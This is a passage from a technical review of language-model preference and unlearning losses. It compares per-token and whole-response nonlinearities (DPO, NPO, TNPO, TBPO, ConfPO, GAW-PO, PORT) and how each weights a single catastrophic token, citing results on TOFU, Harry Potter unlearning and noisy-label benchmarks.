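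The two differ only by a constant, which has no effect on training. Lowering beta shrinks all the scores together and so leads to this limit. Qi and colleagues use a per-step loss for fine-tuning, multiplied by 2/beta, and show that for small beta it becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which raises the log-probability of the training text. For large beta it becomes a hinge, which pushes at full strength on every token below its reference probability and not at all on the others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that the small-beta limit in unlearning is gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text without ever stopping.

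Now fix the log-ratios of example (b) at −10 for the bad token and +0.2 for the others, and vary beta:

| Beta | Total score | Sum-first weight, every token | Per-step weight, bad token | Per-step weight, good tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 0.000055 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.4995 |

At a beta of 0.1, the bad token has 2.7 times as much weight in the per-step loss as in the sum-first loss, and at 0.01 only 1.1 times as much. The dramatic version of the example uses a realistic log-ratio of −10, since the lowest log-ratios in the DPO run of Im and colleagues clustered around that value. But its beta of 1 is not realistic for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best betas for DPO, over several models and tasks, lay between 0.003 and 0.1.

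A small beta doesn't guarantee that the order is harmless, though, because the straight-line approximation of the sum-first loss is accurate only when the total is small. For example, if a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.5, and beta is 0.01, then each score is 0.005 and each per-step weight is 0.499. The scores add up to 5, so the sum-first weight is 0.007. Long responses can therefore saturate a sum-first loss even when beta is small enough to keep every individual token's score far from the curved part of the function.

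For the same reason, it makes little sense to move the nonlinearity inside the sum without changing beta. At a beta of 0.01, a token would need a log-ratio of 500 to reach a score of 5, so the per-step loss would in practice be linear, with no saturation to hold the model near its reference. When Wang and colleagues tuned both orders for unlearning, their best beta was 0.5 for NPO and 4 or 5 for TNPO, which applies the same weight formula to each token instead of to the whole response. With a beta of 4, a token reaches a score of 5 once its probability has fallen by a factor of about 3.5. Comparing the two orders at the same beta would mostly compare two strengths of regularisation.

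### How the shape of the function matters

The log-sigmoid can at most double the weight of an outlier because it approaches a straight line for bad scores. Other functions weight the same outlier very differently. The table shows five of them applied per token to the concentrated response in (a), which has one token at −10 and 99 at 0. The squared and cubic losses have a target score of 1.

| Function applied to each token | Bad token's weight relative to a neutral token | Bad token's share of the total weight |
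|---|---|---|
| Straight line, −z | 1 | 1% |
| Log-sigmoid, log(1 + exp(−z)) | 2 | 2% |
| Squared, (1 − z)² | 11 | 10% |
| Cubic hinge, (1 − z)³ for z below 1, otherwise 0 | 121 | 55% |
| Plain sigmoid, σ(−z) | 0.0002 | 0.0002% |

If the function is linear, summing before or after it gives the same number. The more steeply a function curves upwards for bad scores, the more it emphasises the worst token, and in the limit only the worst token counts, as in a loss built on the minimum score. This emphasis also makes the loss sensitive to noise. A cubic hinge, for example, would give most of its weight to a single token whose log-ratio is off because two programs rounded differently. The squared loss also penalises tokens that have gone beyond the target.

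*Mind the Gap* (2026) orders preference losses by these tails. For bad values, DPO's log-sigmoid loss grows linearly, the squared loss of a method called IPO grows quadratically, and a cubic hinge grows faster still. But IPO squares the difference between whole responses, so it gives more weight to a badly ranked pair while still weighting all tokens within that pair equally. In a sum-first loss, the shape of the function determines how training weights different responses. It determines how training weights different tokens only in a per-step loss.

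The differences between the shapes largely disappear near zero. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, up to second-order terms, any smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at zero is equivalent to a squared loss with a rescaled beta. For the log-sigmoid, which has a slope of −1/2 and a curvature of 1/4 at zero, the rescaled beta is half the original. The log-sigmoid's weight near zero is about 1/2 − z/4, so a token at −0.1 gets 0.525 and a token at +0.1 gets 0.475. So when beta is small, replacing the log-sigmoid with a square or changing the order of summing and nonlinearity makes little difference.

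The plain sigmoid is flat at both ends, so its weight, σ(z) · σ(−z), peaks at zero and approaches zero for very good and very bad scores. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) proposes a loss of this kind for whole responses and reports that DPO converged faster, because DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. APO-Zero, one of the methods Gorbatovski and colleagues compare, also uses plain sigmoids, one for each response.

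A plain sigmoid applied to each token would nearly ignore the catastrophic one. At a score of −10, it gives that token a weight of 0.000045, about as little as the sum-first loss gives it in example (b), even when there are no good tokens. It would also ignore a spurious spike from rounding, which is the usual reason for choosing a function that flattens for extreme values. Clipping in reinforcement learning flattens in a similar way. But the function depends only on the score, so it can't distinguish a rounding error from a wrong dose that has the same score.

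## Experiments that apply the nonlinearity to each token

A clean test of the order would train two copies of a model with the same data, nonlinear function and range of betas. One copy's loss would apply the function to the sum over tokens, and the other's would apply it to each token before summing. Research on unlearning comes closest to this test. An unlearning loss needs only one response per example, the text the model should forget, so there is no second response to match token by token.

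### One weight for the answer or one for each token

NPO multiplies the rejected half of DPO by 2/beta. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a single weight for the whole answer:

NPO weight = 2σ(−(z₁ + … + zₙ)).

The weight starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. For TNPO, Wang and colleagues compute it from each token's own score instead:

TNPO weight of token i = 2σ(−zᵢ).

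If one holds the weights constant during each training step, TNPO has exactly the gradient of the per-step log-sigmoid loss, multiplied by 2/beta.

In a 40-token answer that contains the name of a prize, training might make 39 of the tokens 20 percent less probable and leave the probability of the name's first token unchanged. NPO, with the beta of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues chose, then gives every token a weight of 0.025, so training on this answer is nearly over while the model still produces the name. TNPO, with their chosen beta of 4, gives the first token of the name a weight of 1 and the other 39 tokens a weight of 0.58 each.

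The measurements are consistent with early saturation. NPO's average weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0, and at betas of 1 and 2 the method had almost converged after 15 of about 60 training steps.

### Forgetting invented authors

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote the authors' profiles, and each author has 20 questions with answers. A model first learns all of them and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent while keeping the rest. The main score is extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete an answer after being given less of it.

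With Llama-2-7B and 5 percent of the data to forget, the results were:

| | Extraction, retained data (higher is better) | Extraction, forgotten data (lower is better) | Forget quality (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 | −32.1 |
| NPO | 0.175 | 0.076 | −9.96 |
| TNPO | 0.502 | 0.016 | −32.1 |

TNPO kept almost three times as much of the data to be retained as NPO did, and left less of the data to be forgotten. It beat NPO on both extraction scores with both Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, at all three shares of data.

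NPO did more damage even though it saturates sooner, plausibly because of its low beta. It applies one weight to the whole answer, so it needs a low beta to keep lowering the probability of tokens the model hasn't yet forgotten. But it then does the same to tokens the model has already forgotten, which brings it close to gradient ascent and wrecks the model.

Forget quality gives the opposite result in this setting. It is the logarithm of a p-value. *Simplicity Prevails* explains that the underlying test checks whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from a model retrained without the forgotten data. TNPO's final forget quality was exactly the same as its initial value. A model that was never trained on an invented author still gives ordinary probabilities to plausible answers about that author, so a model that gives the true answers extremely low probabilities can fail the test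 as badly as one that remembers them.

The exact tie is less suspicious than it looks because the measure seems to take few distinct values. Two other methods share a score of −21.44 in the same setting. Gradient ascent scored −12.4, better than TNPO, but left the model with a general utility of zero. TNPO had better forget quality in four of the six combinations. Wang and colleagues give more weight to extraction because they want to remove the knowledge altogether, which seems the better goal for dangerous knowledge. Imitating a retrained model may matter more for a privacy request.

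### The same betas for both methods

The betas of 0.5 and 4 leave open whether the gain came from the order or from the tuning. Wang and colleagues' tuning runs help to settle this, because they cover the same ten betas for both methods on the same data. After each run they mixed the new parameters with the original ones to recover most of the lost ability, so that they could compare forgetting at similar levels of retention. In the 5 percent setting on Llama-2-7B, the extraction score on retained data ended between 0.745 and 0.784 for both methods at every beta. The scores on forgotten data were:

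| Beta | NPO | TNPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

At small betas the methods perform similarly, as expected if both approach gradient ascent. At larger betas only TNPO improves. NPO never scored below 0.497 at the ten betas tested, so a different choice from this range would not have closed the gap. A beta below 0.05 probably wouldn't have either, because it would bring NPO even closer to gradient ascent, and a related method that is nearly gradient ascent scored 0.57.

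Results in the other settings are less clear. With each method at the best of its ten betas, TNPO also did much better when 10 percent of the data was to be forgotten, scoring 0.15 against 0.54 on Llama-2-7B and 0.21 against 0.43 on Phi-1.5. In the remaining three settings, the best scores differed by about 0.02 or less, too little to interpret without repeated runs. On rephrased text, the advantage in the 10 percent setting on Llama-2-7B shrank to 0.24 against 0.27. Still, this comparison changes the least besides the order of summing and nonlinearity, and TNPO at its best beta never did worse.

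The log-sigmoid may not be essential. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by a power of its current probability, with no reference model. In the 5 percent setting on Llama-2-7B, this gave 0.471 on retained data and 0.005 on forgotten data, about as good as TNPO, and they recommend it as the default because it has only one constant to tune. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared per-token and per-response weights more widely and found that per-token weights often worked better. The benefit seems to come from letting unlearning stop separately for each token, which several functions can do.

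### Forgetting Harry Potter

*CALIBURN* contains a second test of the order. Its loss applies a log-sigmoid to each token, but it compares the token's probability p with 1 − p instead of with a reference model's probability. The weight is therefore large for tokens that the model still predicts with confidence and small for tokens that it has nearly stopped producing. The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on 132 questions and answers about the Harry Potter books, each about 30 tokens long, and changed one component of the loss at a time:

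| Version | Harry Potter knowledge (lower is better) | MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 60.45 |
| Function on each token, p against 1 − p | 0.74 | 59.10 |
| Function on each token, p against a fixed reference | 21.16 | 60.23 |
| Function on the whole response, p against 1 − p | 35.04 | 60.29 |

The first and last of the three trained versions differ in whether they average over tokens before or after applying the nonlinearity. The whole-response version averages the token scores first, while the per-token version applies the function to each token and then averages the losses. In both, the size of the gradient on a token is beta/n times a sigmoid, where n is the response length. With equal betas, the only difference is whether that sigmoid depends on the token's own score or on the response's mean score.

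The mean can stop training early. Suppose the model gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 0.9, and training then reduces the probability of five of them to one in a million. At a beta of 4, the sigmoid for the whole response falls from nearly 1 to 0.13, although the model still gives the other 25 tokens a probability of 0.9. In the per-token version, the sigmoid for each of those 25 tokens stays near 1.

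But the order can't be the whole explanation. The version with a fixed reference also applies the function to each token and is essentially TNPO, yet it removed only about half of the knowledge. In another experiment, which used the full text of the books, the sum-first SimNPO came close to the per-token method. It scored 6.87 on knowledge against 2.29 for the per-token method, and their MMLU scores were nearly equal. A sum-first loss can therefore work well for removing knowledge when the data and tuning are suitable.

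NPO seems sensitive to the choice of beta. On a sample of the Harry Potter questions where the original model scored 40.6, NPO scored 14.7 at a beta of 0.1 but 41.4 at 0.2. We would expect such an abrupt change if a total over many tokens suddenly saturates. But the runs also look noisy, since at a beta of 0.1 the score was 14.7 after five passes over the data and 38.9 after ten. The per-token loss gave consistently low scores at betas of 2, 4 and 6.

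*CALIBURN* also gives the probabilities of single tokens before and after unlearning, the closest any of these experiments comes to showing compensation directly. Among 14 tokens related to Harry Potter, NPO reduced the probability of a piece of "Voldemort" by 100 percent and that of a piece of "Rufus" by 99 percent. It reduced the probability of "Snape" by only 0.6 percent, left that of "Ron" unchanged, and raised that of "phoenix" by 10 percent. Eight of the 14 tokens lost less than 5 percent of their probability or gained some. The per-token loss reduced the probabilities of all 14 tokens, by 16 to 96 percent.

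Compensation would produce this pattern of a few collapsed tokens and many untouched ones. But the two methods also differ in what they compare p with. The 14 tokens come from test questions, so they don't show the loss on any particular training example. NPO also did better on some tokens. For example, a piece of "Azkaban" fell by 51 percent under NPO and by 16 percent under the per-token loss.

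### A large weight doesn't mean an important token

A per-token weight reflects how far a token's probability has moved and is a poor guide to the token's meaning. Wang and colleagues coloured the tokens of several answers by their TNPO weights. In an answer about a writer who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", the first pieces of "illustrious" and "Irwin" had small weights, while "his" had a relatively large one. They call the pattern counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is a flaw. It may be harmless. Under the formula, a token's weight falls once training has made the token less probable, so the small weight on "Irwin" may simply mean that the model had already unlearned the name.

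Yang and colleagues labelled the important tokens in TOFU by hand and found that the model more often gave these tokens a low probability. Weights designed to stop unlearning once the model has forgotten enough tend to be smaller on such tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that NPO and SimNPO also work mainly by stopping in time rather than by focusing on key tokens. If so, moving the function inside the sum keeps a catastrophic token from being forgotten about but doesn't single it out.

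### A preference model for every position

In preference training, applying the nonlinearity to each token involves two responses. Nguyen and colleagues' token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO) compares them position by position and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

Because the two preceding texts differ, the normalising constant Z doesn't cancel as it does in DPO, so the comparison at position t needs a correction:

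d = z(preferred token) + z(rejected token) − beta · log w,

where w is the Z of the rejected response's text so far divided by the Z of the preferred response's. If the preferred response is already in a better position, w is below 1 and d is larger. The loss then attributes part of the preference to the earlier text and pushes less on the current token.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate w in two ways. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to predict log Z. TBPO-A scores tokens by their advantage over what the reference model would do on average, which removes Z but leaves a difference of two KL divergences. Each KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probability distribution is from the reference model's.

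TBPO doesn't use the log-sigmoid. Its loss comes from a wider family of functions, and with the constants in the experiments it reduces to

(exp(−d) − d − 1) / 4.

The push on a position is then (exp(−d) + 1)/4. At d = 0 this is 0.5, the same as for the log-sigmoid. At d = −3 it is 5.3, compared with 0.95 for the log-sigmoid, so bad tokens get much more emphasis. For large positive d it stays above 0.25, so the push on good tokens never vanishes. At the beta of 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues used, the difference is modest for most tokens, because a combined log-ratio of −10 gives a push of 0.93 instead of 0.73.

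They trained two models on UltraFeedback data and averaged the results over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Nonlinearity | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 63.8 | 55.6 |
| DPO | after the sum | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| BPO | after the sum | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| TIS-DPO | after the sum | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| TDPO | after the sum | 67.9 | 58.4 |
| TBPO with w fixed at 1 | at each position | 68.4 | not reported |
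| TBPO-Q | at each position | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| TBPO-A | at each position | 70.5 | 60.7 |

BPO is the most informative baseline because it applies the same family of functions to whole responses. On Llama 3 8B, TBPO without the correction scored 2.7 points higher than BPO, and adding the correction gained about 2 more. The first comparison comes closest here to changing only the order, but TBPO also adds averaging over positions and a limit on length. The BPO figures come from a reimplementation by Nguyen and colleagues, because BPO's inventors had released no code.

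Without the correction for context, TBPO was only 0.5 points ahead of TDPO, the best sum-first method. The standard errors that Nguyen and colleagues report imply an error of about half a point in each average, not counting variation between training runs. So applying the nonlinearity to each token before summing brought no clear advantage over TDPO until they added the correction.

The largest gains were on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TBPO-A reached 79.2 percent and DPO 74.2. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to better decisions early in an answer. In one of their examples, three quarters of the students have a computer and the other 20 don't. The TBPO model sets a quarter of the students equal to 20 and correctly gets a total of 80. The baseline starts by subtracting 20 from 75 and ends with 24.44 students. The example illustrates how an early step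 can affect the final answer, though a single example is weak evidence for their explanation.

On 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset covering helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge model DeepSeek-V3 chose TBPO-A's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for TDPO and 87.5 percent for DPO. This is the most safety-related of the tests, but the judge compared whole answers, so the result provides little evidence about single harmful tokens.

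The emphasis on bad tokens could be a weakness when labels are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10 percent of the pairs, both versions of TBPO lost about 2.9 points. Both still beat DPO trained on clean data, but there was no DPO run on the same noisy data to show which method is more robust.

### Bad tokens that TBPO can miss

TBPO computes its loss only up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the loss covers only the first 40 tokens of each, so a destructive command at token 150 of the rejected response contributes nothing. In DPO, that command would get the same weight as every other token in the pair. If the preferred response is the longer one, its extra tokens get no training either. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a harmful instruction often comes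 after a long, harmless introduction.

Compensation also remains possible within a position, because TBPO adds two token scores before applying the function. Suppose the "5" in the correct dose of a drug has a score of −1 in the preferred response, and the word at the same position in the rejected response has a score of +1. If w is 1, d is zero and the position looks neutral, even though the rejected word may be "the" in a sentence about something else. NPO and TNPO don't have this problem, since they train on one response at a time.

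### Why TDPO still sums first

TDPO treats each token as a separate action and measures the model's drift at every step, so its name suggests a per-step loss. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, write out one variant of it. With S for the total token score of the pair, and K(A) and K(B) for the KL divergences added up over all steps of the preferred and the rejected response, the loss is

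log(1 + exp(−(S + beta · K(A) − beta · K(B)))).

TDPO still applies a single log-sigmoid to the sum over tokens, so good tokens can saturate its loss just as they can in DPO. The same is true of TIS-DPO, which weights the token terms before adding them.

The extra terms can cancel the penalty for a catastrophic token. Suppose the reference model gave the "5" in a preferred response a probability of almost 1, and training has made it 22,000 times less probable. The log-ratio is about −10, and the KL divergence at that position is about +10. Both are multiplied by beta in the sum, so they cancel, even without good tokens to offset the error. TBPO-A scores tokens by the same combination of log-ratio and divergence, so an exact version would also treat this token as neutral. The problem is smaller when the reference model gave the token a lower probability, because the divergence then offsets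 only part of the drop in log-probability.

More detailed signals from each token can help even when a loss keeps NPO's order of summing first and then applying the nonlinearity. DiPO, proposed by Qin and colleagues, compares whole next-token distributions at every step, adds up the results and applies one log-sigmoid. With 10 percent of TOFU to forget, it improved on NPO, reaching a forget quality of 0.86 (as a plain p-value, where 1 is best) against 0.45 for the strongest baseline.

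### Moving the function inside an average

Image generators provide an older example of the change of order. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a DPO loss for such a model contains a total over all T steps, which is expensive to compute. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Wallace, Dang and colleagues write the total as T times an average over steps. Because the log-sigmoid loss l is convex, Jensen's inequality then lets them move it inside the average:

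l(z₁ + … + z_T) ≤ (l(T · z₁) + … + l(T · z_T)) / T.

Training minimises the right-hand side, which needs only one randomly chosen step at a time. The change was meant to reduce computation, not to address single bad steps.

This differs from the plain per-step loss because it multiplies each score by T before applying the function, which would have a large effect for language. In the earlier example of one token at −10 and 99 at +0.2, the plain per-step loss gave the bad token about twice the weight of each good one. Multiplying the scores by T = 100 first gives the bad token a weight of 1 and each good token a weight of 0.000000002, so the loss trains almost entirely on the bad token.

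The drawback is that the function then hardly distinguishes a catastrophic error from a small one. A token at −0.1 becomes −10 after the multiplication and also gets a weight of about 1. In a real response, many tokens are slightly below their reference probability, and each would get about as much weight as the catastrophic token.

The bound is also loosest when there is an outlier. The curvature of the log-sigmoid loss is at most 1/4, so the gap between the two sides is at most one eighth of the variance of the multiplied scores. The two losses nearly agree if all steps score about the same. For the response with one bad token, the left side is 0.000055 and the right side is 10.

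### A test with a planted fault

None of these experiments introduces a fault in a single token and then checks whether training removes it. The unlearning tests measure how much of an answer remains after unlearning, and the preference tests score whole answers.

Pairs of responses that differ only in the dose of a drug would be the simplest design but would hardly test compensation. The tokens before the dose cancel exactly in the DPO loss, and those after it nearly cancel, so few tokens could offset the error. A better design would put the wrong dose into rejected responses that also differ from the preferred ones in dozens of harmless words. Researchers would train models with both orders over a range of betas, then measure the probability of the wrong dose at the point where it occurred. If compensation matters in practice, the sum-first model should learn to avoid the harmless words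 but keep writing the wrong dose.

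## Weighting tokens inside the sum

A loss can give a catastrophic token more influence and still apply the nonlinearity after the sum, as DPO does. It multiplies each token score by a weight, adds the results and applies the log-sigmoid loss once:

weighted loss = log(1 + exp(−S)), where S = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ.

With every weight at 1, this is DPO. The designer of a method chooses the weights, while the factors σ(−z) and σ(−S) follow from the loss function. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of token i is −wᵢ · σ(−S), so training pushes that score up with strength wᵢ · σ(−S). A token with weight 5 therefore counts five times in the total and gets five times the push of a token with weight 1. This assumes that training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, as the methods below do.

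The weights determine each token's share of the gradient, but the total still determines the gradient's overall size through the shared factor σ(−S). Multiplying all the weights by the same number has the same effect as multiplying beta by that number.

### A heavier weight on the bad token

Take the earlier response with one bad token at −10 and 99 good tokens at +0.2, with beta at 1. The good tokens keep a weight of 1 throughout:

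| Weight of bad token | Score of bad token | Score of each good token | Weighted total | Push on bad token | Push on each good token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +0.2 | 9.8 | 0.000055 | 0.000055 |
| 2 | −10 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −10 | +0.2 | −30.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −2 | +0.2 | 9.8 | 0.00028 | 0.000055 |
| 5 | −10 | +0.6 | 9.4 | 0.00041 | 0.000083 |

With equal weights, the good tokens outweigh the bad one and the total stays positive. Giving the bad token a weight of 2 brings the total just below zero. A weight of 5 makes the loss 30.2 and raises the bad token's share of the total gradient from 1 percent to 4.8 percent. A per-step log-sigmoid can at most double the gradient on a bad token relative to a neutral one, while a weight can increase it by any factor.

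The last two rows show saturation returning, because a fixed weight only increases how much the good tokens must add to the total to offset a bad one. In the first row, the bad token has recovered to −2, which still leaves it 7.4 times less probable than under the reference model, but the total is back at 9.8 and training on this response has nearly stopped. In the second, the bad token hasn't recovered at all, but the good tokens have improved enough to offset it again. A longer response can have the same effect, since 300 good tokens at +0.2 add 60 to the total, which outweighs the weighted error of −50.

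### Where the weights come from

TIS-DPO estimates a reward for each token. According to *GAW-PO*, the estimate comes from the gap between the probabilities that two contrasting models give the token, and developers have to obtain these models by prompting or separate training.

Saini and colleagues weight tokens by word frequency, giving 0 to about 50 vocabulary entries that each make up more than 0.2 percent of the response tokens and 1 to all others. This can expose a hidden failure without adding weight to the bad token. If 55 of the 99 good tokens above are frequent words, removing them from the sum leaves a total of −1.2, and the push on the bad token rises from 0.000055 to 0.77.

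But the mask can also remove the bad token, and not only when that token is a decimal point. The list of masked tokens for Qwen2.5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits, includes 0, the only token that distinguishes 50 mg from 5 mg. Results also depend heavily on the number of masked entries. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, masking about 50 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4 percent under DPO to 53.1 percent, but masking about 25 gave 48.2 percent and masking about 100 gave 42.7 percent.

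Fodeh and colleagues give extra weight to the tokens they class as critical in structured output. On PV-Miner's patient messages, this raised the F1 score for the most detailed labels from 78.1 to 79.6 (F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels).

The main part of their method, TAB-PO, is a penalty outside the sum. It adds −log p for each token of the preferred response whose probability p is below a threshold, 0.87 in their standard setting. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the total, so good tokens can't cancel it. When Fodeh and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.25, so that the penalty covered only very improbable tokens, the average F1 score fell by 18.3 points on PV-Miner and by 4.3 on the scientific texts of SciERC. The gain from the weights was much smaller.

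### Keeping only the improbable tokens

ConfPO (Yoon et al.) weights tokens using the probabilities assigned by the model being trained. At each step, it computes the average probability of the tokens in a response, then gives a weight of 1 to tokens at or below that average and 0 to the rest. It then averages the log-probabilities of the kept tokens and proceeds like SimPO, with one log-sigmoid for each pair of responses. It needs no second model and no extra pass through the model being trained.

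At the start of training, this rule kept about 40 percent of the tokens. The loss averages over only those tokens, so each one weighs 2.5 times as much as in SimPO. The rule keeps low-probability tokens because low probability is linked to large gradients. In the sorting puzzle, the rule keeps the wrong answer "1" but drops the second digit of "22", which is easy to predict once the model has written the first.

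Yoon and colleagues trained two 7B to 8B models on UltraFeedback and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Tokens in the loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| At or below average probability (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| The same share, chosen at random | 23.3 | 24.0 |

Choosing tokens at random did worse than using every token, so the benefit doesn't come from training on fewer tokens. Training only on the tokens above the average didn't help, even though the model learned to tell the pairs apart by those tokens. On the instruction-tuned versions of the two models, ConfPO beat SimPO by 2.1 and 0.3 points.

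Applying the same rule to DPO gained 5.2 points on Mistral and 4.0 on Llama. That comparison is weaker because it used public DPO models trained by Meng and colleagues, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gap.

A low probability is only a rough sign of a token's importance. Jiang and colleagues found that the later tokens of a wrong passage are more probable than its first token, so ConfPO would tend to keep the start of an error and drop the rest. If the harm lies in the rest, as in a destructive command with an ordinary opening, the harmful tokens may get zero weight.

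### Sparing useful tokens in the rejected response

A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain several correct steps before its mistake, and DPO pushes all of them down. *GAW-PO* proposes to reduce this damage by asking, for each rejected token, whether making it less probable would also make the preferred response less probable. The method computes the weights once, before training:

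1. It attaches a small set of extra parameters to the frozen model and uses them only to measure gradients.
2. For each pair, it computes the direction in which those parameters would have to move to make the preferred response more probable. It also averages these directions over the whole dataset.
3. For each rejected token, it computes the direction that would make that token more probable, takes the dot product with both directions from step 2, and keeps the larger result, s.
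4. It divides s by the largest absolute value of s in the response and sets the weight to the sigmoid of minus the result.

A rejected token whose direction agrees with the preferred response gets a low weight. The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73 because the input to the sigmoid is between −1 and 1. Even the rejected token with the highest weight is therefore pushed down less than in DPO, and its weight is at most 2.7 times the lowest. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. If the probability of one of them collapses, lowering the probability of the rejected response offsets less of the loss than it would in DPO.

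The experiments trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs with beta set to 0.1 and averaged scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering over three runs. GAW-PO scored 42.0, TIS-DPO 41.3 and DPO 41.0, and the model before preference training scored 39.9. TIS-DPO's lead over DPO was as small as in the TBPO experiments, and two other token-weighting methods, TI-DPO and AAO, scored slightly below DPO. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and by 3.4 on a coding test, but scored 3.5 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

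The difference was much larger at small betas. DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any beta tested. At 0.002, the log-ratios of a pair must add up to 500 before the total score reaches 1, so saturation does little to stop the push on rejected tokens. Unlearning losses close to gradient ascent carried the same danger. Halving the push on rejected tokens should help by itself, but random weights and uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones, so the choice of tokens also matters.

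This makes GAW-PO good evidence that weights can prevent collateral damage. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic tokens, because the method never raises a weight above 1 and fixes all weights before training. If a token becomes catastrophic during training, its weight does not increase. Computing the weights also took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

### Turning tokens down when the label may be wrong

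Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from the problem of wrong labels. If an annotator has marked the worse response as better, every token in the pair gets a push in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient and find the weight that minimises it:

weight ∝ exp(−λ · η · G).

Here η is the probability that the label is wrong, G is the size of the gradient at that position and λ is a constant. The formula gives a low weight to a position where a wrong label is likely and would have a large effect.

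Since η is unknown and G is expensive to compute, PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all tokens in the current batch by the probability the model gives them, from 0 for the least probable to 1 for the most. With F for this rank, both tokens at a given position of the pair get the weight

1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F(rejected token) − F(preferred token))).

If the model assigns the rejected token a much higher probability than the preferred one, PORT treats this as a sign that the label may be wrong. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The two tokens may also come from unrelated parts of their sentences, as in TBPO.

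With these constants, the weights run from 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT gives every token more weight than DPO does. It raises the weight of doubtful tokens less than that of the others, and the average weight of about 1.5 acts like a larger beta.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of some pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset, trained on the result and had a separate model judge whether the answers were safe. The share of safe answers was:

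| Labels swapped | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

β-DPO is a robust method that works on whole responses. PORT's lead over it grew with the share of wrong labels. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with 30 percent of labels swapped, PORT raised the win rate of LLaMA2-7B from DPO's 56.8 percent to 67.6. With Qwen3-4B, it was level with SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on.

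These results show that PORT performs well with wrong labels, but they don't show that weighting some tokens less than others is the reason. The experiments swapped the labels of whole pairs, and none of the baselines weights tokens individually. When the model's predictions conflict with a label at many positions, PORT lowers the weights at all of them, which in effect lowers the weight of the whole pair.

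### Are outliers noise or signal?

ConfPO keeps tokens with large gradients because the model can learn the most from them. The formula behind PORT gives these tokens less weight because a wrong label does the most damage there. The probability of a wrong label is the same for every token in a pair, so the formula ranks tokens within a pair by gradient size alone. It gives the highest weights to the tokens with the smallest gradients, which ConfPO tends to discard.

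PORT's substitute lowers the weight when the rejected token is probable or the preferred token is improbable. ConfPO also discards probable tokens in the rejected response, so the disagreement narrows mainly to the preferred response. If training has made the "5" in a correct dose nearly impossible while the rejected token at that position is still probable, ConfPO keeps the "5". With a rank difference of 0.9, PORT gives it a weight of 1.15, near the bottom of its range.

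*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026), which adapts TIS-DPO to training a small model from a larger one, gives a related argument for treating outliers as noise. Like TIS-DPO, it takes large fluctuations in reward within a response as a sign of a noisy label. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the preferred response has the lower average reward. For two responses of 100 tokens whose expected averages differ by 0.5, the bound is 0.002 if each token's reward can vary over a range of 2, and 0.94 if it can vary over a range of 20. The theorem therefore gives almost no guarantee that the average identifies the better response when rewards can be extreme.

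However, the theorem gives only a high upper limit on the probability that an extreme token reward is noise, and the actual probability could still be zero. If a response gives a wrong dose, for example, a single extreme reward would be correct. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are independent, which is doubtful for words in the same sentence.

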